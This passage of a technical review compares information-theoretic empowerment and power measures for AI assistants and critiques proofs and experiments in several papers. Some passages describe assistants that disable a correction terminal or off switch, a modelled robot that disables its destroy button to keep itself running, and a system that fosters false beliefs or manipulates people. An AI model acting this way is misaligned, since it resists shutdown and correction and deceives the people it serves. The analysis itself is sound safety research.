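| Mutual information, goal unknown | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information, goal known | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, goal unknown | 0 | 1 |

Once an observer knows the goal, the press is certain in advance and provides no information. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) argues that conditional mutual information often misrepresents a causal flow because it conditions on distinctions that do not belong to the channel. The goal is such a distinction here, since the lamp responds to the button regardless of why someone pressed it.

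Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person's behaviour is deterministic given their goal, the directed information given the goal is always zero. The goal and the starting state determine the first action, the next state then determines the second, and so on. Someone who knows the goal and the states so far therefore learns nothing more from seeing the actions. If an observer does not know the goal, any information the person generates for them is information about the goal.

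Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider this the typical case, because pursuing a goal rationally tends to make behaviour deterministic. They conclude that pursuing a goal is the opposite of maximising directed information, which requires randomness. They also state that none of the quantities they study measures how much control a person exerted.

Consider three people at the junction, with both doors permanently open. Each wants one of the two rooms, with equal probability:

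| Behaviour | Observer does not know the goal (bits) | Observer knows the goal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the room they want | 1 | 0 |
| Heads for the room they want 90% of the time | 1 | 0.469 |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 1 |

All three have a capacity of 1 bit, because the doors are the same. Purposeful and aimless people get the same score if the observer doesn't know their goal, but if the observer knows it, less purposeful people score higher. An assistant that learned a person's goals and included them in the state would therefore record a fall in empowerment, even if it left the doors unchanged.

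Hadi reports that Abel's talk included a similar result for artificial agents that repeatedly chose between two options with random payoffs. Agents that started with pessimistic estimates of the payoffs stuck to one option and had low empowerment, while optimistic agents explored more and had higher empowerment.

Influence can also be hidden when two effects cancel. In an example from Ay and Polani, one random decision sets two switches to the same position, and a lamp lights only if the switches differ. The lamp is always off, so the decision provides 0 bits of information about it. If someone held the second switch fixed, the decision would determine whether the lamp was on, and the information flow would be 1 bit. Passive observation can't reveal this influence because the switches never differ.

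Seitzer and colleagues' results partly solve the problem for people with strong habits. Suppose someone at the junction goes left 99 times out of 100. Their empowerment is 0.081 bits if both doors are open and exactly zero if the left-hand door is always locked. With a complete state and enough data, any positive value is evidence of influence, even though its size depends mostly on habit.

### A switch the person can reset

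Suppose a person sets a switch to one of two positions by flipping a coin. If they can reset the switch at every step, with a new flip each time, their current choice determines the next state but gives no information about the state after that, which depends only on the next choice. If the first choice instead locks the switch permanently, it gives 1 bit of information about every later state. A designer who maximized the information a single action gives about the state two steps later would therefore lock the switch, even though the person can do more with one they can reset.

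The connecting door showed a gradual form of this preference for lock-in. Here are the values for the switch, with γ = 0.9 for the discounted sums:

| Measure | Switch the person can reset (bits) | Switch that locks (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One action, next state | 1 | 1 |
| One action, state two steps later | 0 | 1 |
| Two actions, state after the second | 1 | 1 |
| Two actions, both states (directed information) | 2 | 1 |
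| Discounted sum, next state | 10 | 1 |
| Discounted sum, state two steps later | 0 | 1 |
| Discounted sum, random horizon | 0.07 | 1 |

As with the connecting door, summing over time removes the preference for lock-in only if the measure uses the next state. With the random horizon used in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the total for the resettable switch is (1 − H(γ/2))/(1 − γ), where H(γ/2) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability γ/2. This is below 1 bit for every γ between 0 and 1, so for this person the resettable switch never scores higher than the one that locks, whatever the discount.

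If both actions are the signal and the final state is the outcome, the measure is the same whether or not the person can reset the switch. The last choice determines the final state when they can, and the first choice determines it when they can't. Lock-in no longer scores higher, but the chance to reconsider adds nothing. If the outcome includes every state along the way, that chance does raise the score, because each step at which the person can set the switch adds 1 bit. However, this also counts pointless flicking back and forth, so ten changes of the switch add 10 bits even if only its final position matters to anyone.

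The zero at two steps also depends on the person choosing afresh. Most people are more consistent, and there are at least two reasons why they might be. One person tends to leave the switch where it is and, at the second step, moves it only one time in ten. Another has a lasting private preference, sets the switch accordingly, and slips one time in ten at the second step. Over two steps their records look identical. If a coin makes the first choice, the results differ:

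| Why the second choice usually repeats the first | First choice by the person (bits) | First choice by a coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The person tends to leave the switch alone | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| The person has a lasting preference | 0.531 | 0 |

The first person leaves the switch where the coin flip put it nine times out of ten, so the first action affects the later state. The second person resets the switch, so their 0.531 bits come from the hidden-goal problem again. Although the switch works, their first press is like pressing the disconnected button, because it predicts the later state without affecting it. For someone with stable preferences, a one-action measure at a longer horizon can therefore reflect how constant those preferences are more than how long the effects of their actions last.

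### The power to change the assistant

All of these calculations hold the assistant's policy fixed, so the policy is part of the channel, just like the lamp's wiring. Two assistants might both leave the doors at the junction open, though only one would change its behaviour if the person gave it new instructions. The person's empowerment is the same with either assistant, because neither the signal nor the outcome involves a change of policy.

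One proposed measure of corrigibility, the degree to which an AI system lets people correct it, makes that change the outcome:

max I(πᴴₜ; πᴿₙ | sₜ, πᴿₜ)

The measure is the maximum mutual information between the person's policy at the present step t and the assistant's policy at a later step n. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among the policies that the person can think of and follow. If the person can use a terminal to keep the assistant's current policy or install any of three others, the value is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant disables the terminal first, the value is 0. The value is also 0 if the assistant has an unchangeable policy of copying the person's movements. The person's actions then predict the assistant's actions perfectly, but the person cannot change the copying policy.

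Manipulation lowers the value if it leads the person to install the same assistant policy whichever policy they follow themselves, but ordinary persuasion doesn't lower it as long as the person could still follow a policy of resisting it.

A high value doesn't guarantee obedience. If the assistant always installs the opposite of the policy the person requests, the requested and installed policies share just as much information as if it had obeyed. Adding options for trivial changes also raises the value. The measure ignores the burden a correction places on the person. In an extreme case, an assistant could kill the person, adopt the policy they had asked for, and still score highly. The measure describes whether there is a way to correct the assistant, but it would be dangerous for a capable system to maximise it.

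Another option is to include the assistant's program in the state, so that ordinary empowerment counts changes to it. Effective empowerment would still give these changes little weight, because people rarely make them. If a person uses an off switch in one step out of a thousand, the choice of whether to use it has an entropy of 0.011 bits, which is the most the switch can contribute per step. An assistant that disabled the switch could make up the loss by locking a door slightly less often. Capacity doesn't depend on how often the person uses the switch, so an off switch considered by itself counts for 1 bit.

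### The case for measuring actual behaviour

Giving unused options full weight may mean counting many futures that don't interest the person. Capacity is a maximum over trial actions that, as Tiomkin and colleagues emphasise, the agent never carries out. The defence of the fixed-policy measure is that it counts influence only over futures that the person's behaviour makes relevant.

An example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues supports this defence. A person wants to enter one of four rooms, and the assistant can offer one of two arrangements, each lasting three steps. In the first, the person can flip any of seven toggles or wait at each step, but cannot enter the rooms. In the second, the toggles are frozen, and the person can enter any room but cannot leave it. The first arrangement allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, while the second allows 13, since the person can enter any of the four rooms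 at any of the three steps, or wait throughout.

| Arrangement | Capacity (bits) | Directed information the person generates (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 9 | 0 |
| Rooms | 3.70 | 2 |

An assistant that maximised capacity would offer the toggles, while one that maximised the fixed-policy measure would offer the rooms, because a person trying to reach a room never touches a toggle. The person isn't at fault for leaving capacity unused, since someone with four possible goals needs at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence to express them, however much the environment allows.

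The 2 bits depend on the observer not knowing which room the person wants. That assumption suits an assistant that serves many people, or one person whose aims change from day to day. Even if each person has a fixed goal, behaviour varies across the group, and the variation shows which options people use. For one person with a single known goal, both arrangements score zero, so the fixed-policy measure cannot distinguish them.

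Information flow is compatible with this defence because it weights each action by how often people take it and counts only the effects of the action itself. To calculate it, the designer needs either occasional randomised actions or a causal model that includes people's goals.

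## Does a higher value mean that the person gets what they want?

All the measures so far describe how a person's actions relate to later states. Attainment is the probability that a person who pursues a given goal reaches it. Raising those measures can conflict with attainment, because people often reach a goal by giving up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that obstructed the family to protect those choices would be working against them. The same paper nevertheless includes a theorem that links effective empowerment to how well people do by their own standards.

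### A theorem that links empowerment to reward

The theorem gives each person a reward function R over the states. The value Q of an action is the total discounted reward the person can expect after taking it. The person is noisily rational and chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where β measures how rational they are. If one action has value 1 and the other has value 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 does so 99% of the time. Theorem 3.1 then states that, for γ close enough to 1,

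√E ≤ (β/e) J

Here E is the discounted sum of effective empowerment in nats, J is the average value that people obtain, and e is about 2.718. Rearranging the inequality gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so a given amount of empowerment would guarantee a minimum reward. On a scale where the best possible value is 1, the minimum for E = 0.01 nats is 0.27 when β = 1 and 0.027 when β = 10. The guarantee would therefore be weakest for the most rational people, who have the highest β.

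The theorem makes two further assumptions. People's rewards are spread evenly, so that every way of dividing a fixed total among the states is equally likely. Every state must also be reachable. The proof has four steps:

1. It replaces the sum over single actions with the information that a run of actions gives about one future state.
2. As γ approaches 1, the future state moves so far away that the process forgets the present state and actions. The person's reward function still shapes what they do, so the proof argues that the actions give no more information about the future state than about the reward function.
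3. It limits the information about the reward function. If a noisily rational person chooses among k actions with values between 0 and 1, the entropy of their choice is at least ln k − (β/e)². Knowing the reward function therefore reduces uncertainty about the action by at most (β/e)² nats.
4. It multiplies this ceiling by the square of the value the person expects, which gives (βJ/e)², and takes the square root of both sides.

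### Why the proof does not establish it

Step 2 relies on the data-processing inequality. If one quantity affects a third only through a second, the third cannot give more information about the first than the second does. Rewards influence actions, and actions influence the future, so the natural order is reward, action, future state. In that order, the inequality limits what the future state reveals about the reward, but the proof needs a different bound, so it uses the order action, reward, future state. This order requires that the action gives no further information about the future once the reward is known, which is false at ordinary horizons. If a person at the junction flips a coin to choose between the two open doors, their action gives 1 bit of information about which room they end up in and none about any reward.

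The proof's order does make sense in the limit. Once an action's effect on the process has faded, the action can help predict the future only by revealing a lasting goal. The left-hand side then measures only the hidden-goal effect seen with the disconnected panel, not influence. If there is no lasting goal to reveal, the left-hand side tends to zero. For the switch that a person resets by coin flip at every step, the discounted total falls from 0.07 bits at γ = 0.9 to 0.007 bits at γ = 0.99. In the limit, the theorem would guarantee only that the reward is at least zero.

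The inequality itself can fail if early states have a lasting effect on later ones. As written, the reachability assumption requires only that some pair of policies can reach every state from the starting state. Suppose a person at the junction can go left, go right or wait, both doors are open, and nobody can leave a room after entering it. The assumption holds because the junction and both rooms are reachable from the start. A person with β = 0.1 chooses almost at random, and their total approaches about 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, as the horizon grows. The left-hand side is the square root of that total, which approaches 0.83, but the right-hand side is at most 0.1/e = 0.04 because J is at most 1.

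A separate problem is that step 4 multiplies the ceiling by the expected value, which is at most 1. Multiplying a ceiling by less than 1 can make it too low. Suppose a person has ten actions, each leading to a different outcome, and the outcome they want is worth 1 while the others are worth 0. With β = 1, they choose the right action with probability 0.232. If all ten goals are equally likely, the action gives 0.073 nats of information about the goal. This is below the ceiling of 0.135 nats from step 3, but step 4 lowers the ceiling to 0.007 nats, about a tenth of the true value. The ceiling is also too low if the reward is divided at random among the ten outcomes, as the theorem assumes. The action then gives about 0.0045 nats of information, and the ceiling is 0.0016. Multiplying by the expected value does no harm only if that value is close to 1, which means that the person already gets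 almost everything they want.

The proof also assumes that every value is between 0 and 1. But a person who can stay in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9. The assumption about rewards includes a factor of 1 − γ that would prevent this, but the printed formula also subtracts an unscaled 1/|S| at every step, where |S| is the number of states. With ten states and γ = 0.99, a person who ignored the rewards would then have an average value of −9.9. A reward of 1 received only once, on reaching a goal, would keep values within the range.

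A weaker result does hold for a single choice by a noisily rational person:

I(R; a) ≤ β × (average value of the person's choice − average value of a random choice)

In the example with ten actions, this gives 0.073 ≤ 0.132. If a person's action reveals a lot about their goal, they must be doing better than chance. However, this result concerns information about the goal, not the future state, so it does not show that raising effective empowerment raises reward. The scores in the grid and kitchen experiments don't depend on the theorem, but they are evidence only about those tasks.

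### A chain of four quantities

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect attainment to capacity through the information that a trajectory reveals about the person's goal, which they call goal revelation. Writing G for the goal, A for the person's actions and S for the trajectory, they prove that

B ≤ I(G; S) ≤ I(A → S) ≤ max I(A → S)

The first quantity, B, is a lower bound calculated from attainment. The second is goal revelation. The third is the directed information that the person's behaviour generates for an observer who doesn't know the goal. The fourth is capacity, the maximum over all ways of behaving.

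For the floor, imagine an observer who watches the trajectory and names whichever goal it satisfies. If no trajectory can satisfy two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. A result known as Fano's inequality converts the error rate into a limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty. With N equally likely goals and an average attainment of c,

B = log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

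where H(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. The floor is zero if c is no better than a random guess. With four goals, it takes these values:

| Average attainment | Least information about the goal (bits) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.79 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 100% | 2 |

The second link holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that directed information equals goal revelation plus any information the actions generate that the goal does not explain, such as the effects of idle or random moves. They need directed information because people react to what they see. Suppose a person waves whenever the weather matches their wishes. An observer learns nothing about those wishes from the weather alone, but can infer them from the weather and the wave together. The ordinary data-processing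 inequality therefore does not apply.

The third link holds because the person's actual behaviour is one of the options over which capacity takes the maximum.

The chain implies that a low value limits how often the person can get what they want. If a situation has a capacity of 0.5 bits and the person is equally likely to have any of four mutually exclusive goals, their average attainment cannot exceed about 65%, however skilful they are. But this limit applies only to information about the whole trajectory. With the switch that a person can reset, a random first setting gives 0 bits of information about the final position, even if the person always ends with the position they want. Low effective empowerment for a single action therefore does not prove that attainment is low.

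A high value does not guarantee that the person gets what they want, because none of the links holds in reverse. A person who ignores their goal and acts at random can generate a lot of directed information while revealing nothing about the goal. The other two links fail in reverse for reasons that matter more when designing an assistant.

### The toggle board

In the earlier example with seven toggles and four rooms, the toggles had the higher capacity, at 9 bits to 3.70. But a person who wants to enter a room never succeeds while the toggles are active, and always succeeds when the assistant frees the doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general case for m toggles, N rooms and T steps. The toggles have a capacity of T log₂(m + 1) bits and the rooms log₂(NT + 1). The toggles' capacity is higher whenever there are at least N + 1 of them, and adding toggles or steps widens the gap without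 limit. With two rooms, three toggles and a single step, the capacities are 2 bits for the toggles and 1.58 for the rooms.

This result is about capacity. Effective empowerment avoids the mistake as long as the person keeps trying to enter a room. But a person who cannot get in may give up and choose among the seven toggles and waiting with equal probability. Their behaviour then generates 3 bits per step, or 9 bits in total, while a person who walks straight into the room they want generates only 2. An assistant that maximised the information in actual behaviour would then also choose the toggles, because the person's frustration would produce the higher score.

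### The scrambled interface

The second counterexample needs no irrelevant options. A person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one they ask for 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in the same way whichever goal they asked for. An observer can work out the goal from the outcome except after a failure, so the outcome reveals 0.9 bits. Now suppose someone rewires the interface to deliver the other goal instead, with the same failure rate. The outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the rewiring can work out the goal as often as before. Attainment falls from 90% to zero, and the floor B falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

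Mutual information depends on how well the outcomes distinguish the goals or actions, and exchanging the labels does not affect this. The counterexample therefore applies to capacity and effective empowerment alike. An interface that swaps the requests at random, with probability one half, shows how misleading the resulting ranking can be:

| Interface | Capacity (bits) | Information generated by behaviour (bits) | Attainment |
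|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the request | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Always delivers the other goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Swaps the goals at random | 0 | 0 | 45% |

An assistant that maximised either measure would choose the interface that is always wrong over the one that is right almost half the time. This choice has some merit because a person who notices a consistent swap can ask for the opposite of what they want and succeed 90% of the time, whereas nobody can adapt to a random swap. The zero attainment in the second row assumes that the person never learns. Unlike attainment, which describes how well a particular user does, the information measures describe what an ideal user could do with the interface.

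This problem has arisen in interface design. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) points out that randomly rearranging the keys of an assistive interface leaves the information between the user's commands and the next state unchanged. The paper therefore adds a second term to the objective, the information between the present state and the user's command. It assumes that users give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, so a bad layout would lower this term. This remedy depends on how users react, whereas a measure of attainment reflects the rearranged keys directly, provided that its model of the user is accurate.

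### Checking attainment in a working system

The floor B requires goals that exclude one another, but a person's possible goals usually overlap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor for overlapping goals. It compares the success rate, which is the share of interactions in which the person achieves the goal they were pursuing, with the rate expected by chance. The chance rate is the average number of goals an interaction satisfies divided by the number of candidates. Goal revelation is at least the relative entropy of the success rate with respect to the chance rate. Suppose there are ten equally likely candidate goals, the average interaction satisfies three of them, and people achieve their own goal 90% of the time. The success rate is then 0.9 and the chance rate is 0.3, which gives a floor of 1.15 bits.

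A designer can estimate both rates from records of past interactions if the records show which goal each person was pursuing. An assistant built to avoid guessing at goals does not collect this information, so someone has to ask the users. The designer also has to look at the rates themselves, because consistent failure is informative too. If people never achieve their own goal but the average interaction still satisfies three others, the floor is 0.51 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor for monitoring but advise against training on it, because rewarding a system for its score makes the score unreliable.

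### How often the measures agree

To find out how common such counterexamples are, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal.

The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Average attainment was about 47%, compared with 20% for a random choice. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty about the goal, 1.687 remained because different actions could lead to the same outcome. Another 0.138 remained because two goals had the same best action in a third of the states.

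The measures often ranked different states highest. Capacity and goal revelation had the same top state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the attainment floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. Most of the disagreements were also small. On average, the state with the highest attainment floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for capacity. The rankings were less similar in larger environments. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) between capacity and goal revelation fell from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

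The simulation's design favoured agreement between capacity and people getting what they want. Every outcome was a goal, so it had nothing like the toggles, and no interface was scrambled. The person was fully rational, and each episode lasted one step. In settings like these, maximising capacity would usually help people. The simulation does not measure how often real environments resemble these settings. A world with many controllable details that nobody cares about is closer to the toggle board.

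### Measuring power by what people can attain

A designer who cares about attainment can measure it directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from a list of goals that a person might have, each defined as a set of states. For each goal g, they calculate the discounted probability c(g) that the person would reach it if they pursued it. They then combine these probabilities into a measure of the person's power in bits:

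power = log₂ Σ c(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. If a person can reach any of k goals with certainty and none of the others, their power is log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, two goals that the person can reach with certainty give 1 bit, and four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both situations would give 1 bit.

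They compare this measure with capacity for a rational person who makes a single choice, where the outcomes are the goals. For ζ = 1, the attainment measure is at least as large as capacity. For example, at the junction with each door locked one time in ten, the attainment measure is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.848 bits and capacity is 0.531 bits. The attainment measure can be smaller than capacity if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower attainment but not capacity.

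How a measure treats mistakes changes what an assistant would do. Suppose the assistant decides how many options to offer a noisily rational person with β = 3, who wants exactly one of them. With 19 options, the person picks the right one 53% of the time, and their power is 2.40 bits for ζ = 2. With 100 options, they pick it only 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.51 bits. Capacity, however, rises from 4.25 to 6.64 bits. If the person is equally likely to want each option, effective empowerment rises by the same amount, because even a mistaken choice determines what happens next.

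Mistakes can also justify asking for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person chooses between two irreversible actions and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If the assistant obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96. Asking twice gives a slightly lower value than asking once, because it adds delay and more chances to make a mistake.

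Heitzig and Potham also combine the power of several people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

This sum is over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain for another person who starts with 1 bit. The mutual information between one person's actions and the future involves no such judgement about how to weigh people against each other.

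Unlike effective empowerment, the attainment measure needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would behave for each goal. The choice of list can determine the result. On the toggle board, suppose the goals are to enter each of the four rooms or to stay outside. The person then has 0 bits of power with the toggles active and log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with the doors free. But the person can reach 64 arrangements of the toggles within three steps, so if every distinct state of the world counts as a goal, the toggles give log₂ 64 = 6 bits and again score higher than the free doors. Someone therefore has to decide that entering a room is a goal and that a particular pattern of toggles is not.

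Heitzig and Potham do not claim that their measure is safe to maximise. They warn that a system might adopt convenient but inaccurate models of the world, the people in it or their goals, which would let it overrate its results. In their model of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because once destroyed it could never help again. A system might also encourage people to hold false beliefs about one another if this made their goals easier to attain. Heitzig and Potham base these conclusions on simplified models and informal arguments, and report no experiments.

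### What a measure of power should do

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) compares several measures of power in a case where an AI system can only give advice and a person follows it some of the time. The paper sets four conditions for a measure. It should not depend on an assumed distribution of reward functions. It should reflect the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes are. It should assign no power to a system whose messages have no effect, and should assign a system that the person always obeys the same power as an agent that acts directly. It should also allow a person's loss to be calculated by subtracting what they actually attain from what they could originally attain.

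Oberman judges that empowerment fails the last condition. On the toggle board, for example, moving from the rooms to the toggles adds 5.30 bits of capacity, but the person loses everything they wanted. He finds that POWER, which averages the best achievable value over many reward functions, fails the first two conditions. He describes an earlier version of Heitzig and Potham's work as the closest to his own approach, which defines a person's power as the value they can guarantee whatever the system advises. His measure of loss uses the person's original utility function instead of a list of goals, so it is better suited to analyzing what a person has lost than to use in an assistant that does not know what the person wants.

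Oberman also notes that the choice of measure matters less when one situation allows every future that another allows, and perhaps more. The person can then do at least as well in the first situation, whatever they want. Oberman includes capacity among the measures that are never lower in that situation. An assistant that only adds options therefore cannot lower a person's capacity or the best result they could achieve, although a noisily rational person may still be worse off with more options.

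Effective empowerment can fall when a person gains options, because it also depends on what the person does with them. Unlocking the door between the two rooms takes nothing away from the person, who can choose not to use it. But if they sometimes wander through it, unlocking it lowers the discounted total that *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses.

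## What happens to users and bystanders when an assistant is trained to raise it?

In most of the earlier experiments, an assistant helped a simulated person in a grid or a game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* studies programming, where many people already use language models to suggest the next lines of code. A suggestion often starts well but continues past the point where the programmer would have written something else, so the programmer has to find and fix the wrong part. The study trains an assistant to write code that a language model can predict and to stop where the programmer's next choice is uncertain.

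### Writing up to the next decision

The state is the program text so far. The assistant suggests a continuation, and the person accepts or rejects it and then adds text, or declares the program finished. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training data come from finished programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate how probable the next token was, then the next two tokens together, and so on, given only the text before the cut.
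3. Keep the longest continuation whose surprise, −log₂ of its total probability, is below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation when it sees the text before the cut.

Nobody has to rate the suggestions. The model that measures predictability isn't given the problem the programmer is solving, so uncertainty about the programmer's aim counts as uncertainty about the text.

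With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a total probability above 2^(−0.32) = 0.80. When two tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.5 (1 bit), so the assistant stops at once. But the assistant can also stop where there is no real decision. If every token has a probability of 0.95, four tokens have a joint probability of 0.81 and five have 0.77, so the continuation ends after four.

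### From empowerment to unpredictable typing

The derivation starts from effective empowerment. If a is the person's next token, s the text so far and g the future text, then

I(a; g | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | g, s) ≤ H(a | s)

The subtracted entropy cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives an upper bound on empowerment. This bound is an average over everything the person might write, but the record contains only what they did write. The study therefore estimates it from that one sample as −log₂ π̂(a | s), where π̂ is the probability the language model assigns to the token. If the bound is low, the person's typing has little empowerment, and the assistant may as well do it for them.

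When an assistant supplies predictable text, it brings the user's next decision closer. Suppose 20 predictable tokens come before a choice worth 1 bit. With a discount of γ = 0.9 per token, the choice counts for 0.12 bits if the user types those tokens one by one, and for the full bit if the assistant supplies them at once.

An entropy estimate from a single sample can be far from the true entropy. If a programmer writes the usual token 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.469 bits, but the estimate is 0.152 bits when they write the usual token and 3.322 bits when they don't. With η = 0.32, the rule can continue past the decision when the programmer writes the usual token, but always stops before it when they don't. The assistant sees many examples of the default and few of the alternative, so it learns to fill in the default.

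There is also a problem with the choice of outcome. The study sets γ = 0, which makes the future state the very next one, and that state contains the token the person has just written. Anyone who reads it knows the token, so H(a | g, s) is zero and

I(a; g | s) = H(a | s)

The upper bound is then exact, but the measure has become the unpredictability of the person's typing. In the study's simulated editor, where nobody can delete earlier text, the same is true at every horizon. The consequences of a choice make no difference to its score:

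| The programmer's next choice | Equally likely options | Score (bits) | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket that the syntax requires | 1 | 0 | No alternative works |
| Whether a draw counts as a win | 2 | 1 | Changes the results |
| Which of two sorting methods to use | 2 | 1 | Changes the speed |
| What to call a counter | 4 | 2 | None |

The rule catches many real decisions, because a model without information about the programmer's goals usually can't predict them. It also catches minor choices, such as names, quotation marks and the wording of comments. Excluding the new token from the future text would not fix this, since a programmer who names a counter has to repeat the name later. If the outcome were defined as the program's results, the name would not count, but neither would the choice of sorting method.

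If the assistant stops too early, the programmer has to type a little more. It is more serious if the assistant treats a choice as unimportant because people nearly always make it the same way. If someone approves 99 payments out of 100, each approval carries only 0.014 bits of information. The study suggests extending the method to agents that take predictable actions automatically. Such an agent might also approve the one payment the person would have rejected, whereas a programmer using a code editor can reject a suggestion before it takes effect.

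### Simulated programmers

The simulations used 554 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated test collection. A language model simulated the programmer, adding up to ten tokens per turn for at most 50 turns. The assistant was trained on the same model's attempts at 4,138 other problems, including failed attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. One comparison assistant was trained to write the next 20 tokens from any starting point, and the others had no extra training.

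| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empowerment rule | Trained on next 20 tokens | Untrained, at most 10 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
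| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

Assistants trained with the empowerment rule also beat those trained on the next ten tokens or on continuations of random length. Most of the leads are large compared with the standard errors of one to two percentage points, but when the Qwen 8B assistant was paired with the Llama programmer, the two-point lead over the ten-token version could be chance.

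The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. In the full results, this figure fits only the Llama assistant paired with the Llama programmer, measured against a baseline trained on the next 20 tokens. Across all six pairings, the average improvement over that baseline is about 107%. The abstract of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning version omits the 192% figure.

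Acceptance was a poor guide to usefulness. The Llama programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from the untrained Llama assistant with the ten-token limit and only 32% from the one trained with the empowerment rule, but it solved far more problems with the second. The study therefore adds a score that multiplies each success by

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A correct program that required reading 500 tokens and writing 200 scores 0.86. The empowerment rule had the highest average score in every pairing.

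The simulations show that stopping at uncertain points is better than stopping after a fixed or random number of tokens, but they don't show that any of these assistants helped, because none of the comparisons includes a programmer working alone.

### Eighteen people at an editor

In the user study, 18 people each worked on a small program, either a game in which a player walks on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order that neither they nor the researchers knew. Both assistants used Llama 8B. One was trained with the empowerment rule, while the other had no such training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

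| Result | Empowerment rule | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The 78% is 14 out of 18 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 94%. The reported p-value of 0.015 is the chance of 14 or more such votes if everyone had flipped a coin. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to 0.031. The difference in relevance was not significant (p = 0.24).

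People accepted suggestions from the empowerment assistant at a 31% higher rate than those from the other assistant (p = 0.0002), but the difference was under two percentage points, and they rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either one. The empowerment assistant made fewer suggestions, so each person accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the other. People deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion from the empowerment assistant, but its suggestions were 47% shorter. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, people deleted a larger share of the empowerment assistant's text, 22% compared with 16% for the other assistant.

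The experiment is good evidence that these programmers preferred an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less at a time. It does not show why, because the two assistants differed in training as well as in where they stopped. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations. After a pilot, the researchers chose η = 4, which accepts continuations with a total probability as low as 6%. Three fifty-fifty choices in a row use only 3 of the 4 bits allowed, so this assistant did not reliably stop at the first real decision. The researchers reported no measure of whether people solved more of the problem or felt more in control.

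### The person who is not the user

An assistant can make one person more powerful by limiting what someone else can do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant doesn't need to intend this, since its objective doesn't include the team's lost flexibility.

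To measure the loss, the paper adds up the bystander's discounted empowerment over an episode, J, and compares two assistants in the same environment:

loss = J with a reference assistant − J with the trained assistant

If the result is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The experiments use an assistant that acts at random as the reference.

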